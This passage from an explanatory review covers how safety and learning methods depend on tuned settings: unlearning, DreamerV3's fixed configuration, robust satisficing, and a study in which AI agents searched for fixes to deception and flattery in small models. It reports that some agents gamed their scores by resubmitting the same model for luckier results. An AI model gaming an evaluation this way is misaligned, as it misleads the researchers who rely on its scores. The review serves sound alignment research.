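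The rule chose the same setting as the full distance in eight of nine cases (three methods on three datasets). In the ninth, the distance rose only from 0.08 to 0.11. The researchers applied the rule to the test images they also used to report results, so the experiment shows that retraining is unnecessary but not how well the rule would do with separate validation images. The rule could also go wrong if a setting makes the edited model more accurate on the kept classes than a retrained model would be.

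#### Changes the settings were not tuned for

The researchers then gave each method only five unwanted images, keeping the settings they had chosen with the whole class. UnAct still worked well without retuning, with a distance between 0.21 and 1.37 on the three datasets, while SSD's was between 46 and 90. Choosing SSD's threshold again for five images, with the help of retrained models, hardly improved its distance, so better tuning would not have fixed the problem.

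Other changes were harder. UnAct needed a new way of ranking units for a vision transformer, a different kind of network. The nearest equivalent of the original ranking gave a distance of 95, an almost complete failure, and the new ranking reduced this to 11.5. When the researchers removed five classes one after another from the 20-class model, UnAct's accuracy on the remaining classes fell to 70 per cent. SSD stayed at about 86 per cent but no longer forgot properly.

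The distance also doesn't measure how easily a model can relearn the removed class, which could matter to anyone whose data should be gone. The researchers retrained the edited models for ten short steps, each using five images of the removed class mixed with others. UnAct's accuracy on that class returned to between 33 and 84 per cent, depending on the dataset, while a model that had never seen the class reached at most 1.2 per cent. Blocking the class's label in the output, which removes nothing from the model, gave distances between 0.09 and 0.33. The percentile therefore makes it easier to choose settings at which a model stops predicting a class, but these results don't show that those settings, or any others, would remove the information about that class from the model.

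### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

DreamerV3 is a reinforcement-learning algorithm designed from the start to run with fixed settings. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues describe it in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (*Nature*, 2025). The algorithm learns a model of its environment, predicts what would follow from different actions, and trains on these predictions. The researchers used one configuration on more than 150 tasks, including video games and simulated robots, and reported that it outperformed methods specialised for particular kinds of task.

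Several parts of the design deal with differences in scale. One compresses large numbers with the formula

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

A reward of 1 becomes 0.69, and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9. Because a thousandfold increase in reward becomes only a tenfold increase after compression, very large rewards are less likely to cause enormous updates. The formula keeps the sign, so negative rewards stay negative.

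Another part deals with the bonus for trying varied actions, whose best weight varied a hundredfold between environments in the PPO experiment. If total rewards run from 0 to 10 in one game and from 0 to 1,000 in another, a bonus of 0.1 is noticeable in the first and negligible in the second. DreamerV3 divides the rewards it expects by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, so that one bonus weight can work in both games. It never divides by less than 1, because that would magnify noise in a game with almost no rewards.

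The best evidence that this works beyond familiar tasks comes from the game Minecraft, where finding a diamond takes a long series of steps. Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 there without adjusting it, and it learned to collect diamonds without any human examples. The benefit can't be credited to normalisation in general, because Adkins and colleagues found no normalised variant of PPO that both raised performance and lowered sensitivity. It may depend on how the parts of DreamerV3 work together.

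A safety method could borrow the idea. The therapy chatbot's skill scores add up to at most nine, and a penalty weight of 0.1 is about 1.1 per cent of that. If a developer raised the maximum total to 90, the matching weight would be 1. Stating the penalty as a share of the range would make this correction automatic and remove a source of drift unrelated to safety.

However, DreamerV3 receives a reward in every task, including those that were new to it, so it can measure the scale of the rewards during training and adjust to it. If the chatbot's judge doesn't check for a certain kind of harm, the program gets no signal about that harm to rescale, and a configuration that suits 150 tasks may be the wrong one for preventing that harm.

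### A level of loss the deployer can state

Some settings are hard to choose because the right value depends on future data. Distributionally robust optimisation methods prepare for a distribution shift by training on the worst case within a certain distance of the known data. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) examines a version in which the distance is the smallest average amount the data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If demand for a product is four units higher every day than before, the distance is 4. The hyperparameter is the radius r, the largest shift to guard against. If r is too low, the real shift may exceed it, and if r is too high, the method gives up performance to guard against shifts that never happen.

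Robust satisficing asks for a target level τ (tau) instead, meaning an average loss that the user is willing to accept on familiar data. It then finds the decision with the smallest k for which

average loss under any distribution − τ ≤ k × distance of that distribution from the data

Long and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2023, call k the fragility. A small k means that the loss grows slowly as conditions move away from the known data. A deployer may be able to decide, for example, that a loss 5 per cent above the best achievable today is acceptable, without knowing how large the shift will be. The inequality also applies at every distance, although it permits larger losses at larger distances.

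Li and colleagues prove upper limits on how much worse each method does than the best possible decision under the new conditions. Apart from sampling error and a term common to all the methods, the limits are:

- ordinary training: L × d
- distributionally robust optimisation: L × (the part of d that lies outside the radius) + the cost of guarding against everything inside it
- robust satisficing: k × d + ε

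Here d is the size of the shift, L limits how fast the loss can change with the data, and ε is the extra loss that the user accepts on familiar data. k is never larger than L. Robust optimisation reduces how much of the shift counts towards the harm, while robust satisficing reduces the harm per unit of shift. Both methods increase the loss on familiar data.

#### The shift comes back in

In one of their examples, the decision x is a number from 0 to 1, the data is a single number z, and the loss is |1 − xz|. In the known data z is always 1, so ordinary training gives x = 1, with no loss. Robust optimisation gives the same result for any radius below 1. Robust satisficing with ε at 0.6 gives x = 0.4.

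| Value of z in use | Loss with ordinary training | Loss with robust satisficing (ε = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 |

The deployer in this example can state ε without predicting z, but whether 0.6 was a good choice depends on z. The theoretical limit leads to the same conclusion. For this loss it equals (1 − ε)d + ε, or d + ε(1 − d), so raising ε makes the limit worse if the shift d is smaller than 1 and better if it is larger. The target level is easier to state than the radius, but its best value still depends on the shift.

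Li and colleagues do not claim to have removed this dependence. They cite earlier work showing that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible, and they compare the methods only when the user knows something about the shift. They calculate both the target level and the radius from an assumed shift. If the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, robust optimisation is better in theory, because the size can serve directly as the radius. Robust satisficing can do better when the user knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. For example, if k is 40 per cent of L, robust satisficing has the smaller shift term whenever the assumed shift is at most 60 per cent of the real one.

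Their simulations include cases where robust satisficing would have been a mistake. In one, a shop orders two products before it knows the demand, and running out costs more than having stock left over. For each size of shift, the researchers tried 500 random directions. Robust satisficing did worse overall than ordinary training, by a margin that grew with the size of the shift. In another simulation, ten stores faced an increase in demand of known direction. When the assumed increase was far too small, robust satisficing generally had lower costs than robust optimisation. As the assumed increase grew beyond the real one, it ordered more stock and could cost more than ordinary training.

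A deployer who expects a shift in a known direction, but fears underestimating it, therefore has a reason to prefer the target level. This covers some unseen failures, such as an accident that becomes more common in unfamiliar weather. But both methods vary the data and keep the loss fixed, so they protect against a harm only if the loss counts it. If the loss counts false answers but not deception, a model can meet its target level while deceiving people.

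### Automating the search

The last kind of repair leaves the method as sensitive as before but makes tuning take little effort. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents could tune the hyperparameters and also change the training objective and the data.

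Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier results, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes and receive a score. At the reported price of roughly $4 an hour per agent, a full run costs up to about $960, plus the cost of computing power for training. The researchers paid human experts $150 an hour.

For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

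share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieved 60 per cent of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, while one that achieved 30 per cent on all three would score 0.3. This makes it harder to score well by fixing one version of a failure and neglecting the others. In a separate test, agents that optimised for a single benchmark did not find a fix that generalised, which supports tuning on several stand-in failures instead of one.

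#### Whether the fixes held elsewhere

Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers also applied a selected method for each failure to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. They also had another AI system try to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation, and the treated models did better in almost every comparison.

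These are good results for drift across models and situations, but much weaker evidence about new failures, because the researchers deliberately chose hidden benchmarks that tested the same mechanism in different circumstances. The hidden benchmark for power-seeking used unseen games from the same collection, and the one for deception gave the model a new kind of incentive to deceive. The provoking conversations also targeted the same mechanisms. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as two mechanisms, and warn that a fix for one need not carry over to the other.

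Scores for following instructions also fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers had rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. A developer can see the lower scores and decide whether to accept them, but can't do this for damage to abilities or safeguards that nobody measured.

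Fixing one failure can also make another worse. When Chen and colleagues moved to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 itself, they therefore had agents work on all ten failures together and rejected any fix that significantly worsened one of them. The agents, this time running on Claude Sonnet 5, raised the early version's score in the provoking conversations to 65 per cent in about 60 hours. The version that Anthropic released scored 72 per cent. The search counted only these ten failures, so it could have selected a fix that made some other failure worse.

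A fast search has its own risks. The researchers point out that luck inflated the winning score for each failure, since it was the best of roughly 150. They also flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. The hidden benchmarks protect well against this kind of luck because the agents could not resubmit to them.

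In the formula at the start of this section, cheaper tuning mainly reduces the search error. It could do more if developers used the savings to hold out each of the ten failures in turn. That would show how much good settings change from one failure to another, which the hidden benchmarks could not show. This would be expensive to do by hand, but with tuning at these prices it looks affordable.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. They suggest training a model on the history of earlier AI systems to predict which new failures the next system will have, so that developers can build tests before release. They also propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full evaluation. If it worked, developers could start tuning against the failure soon after somebody noticed it, though that would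 be too late if the first occurrence had already done irreversible harm.
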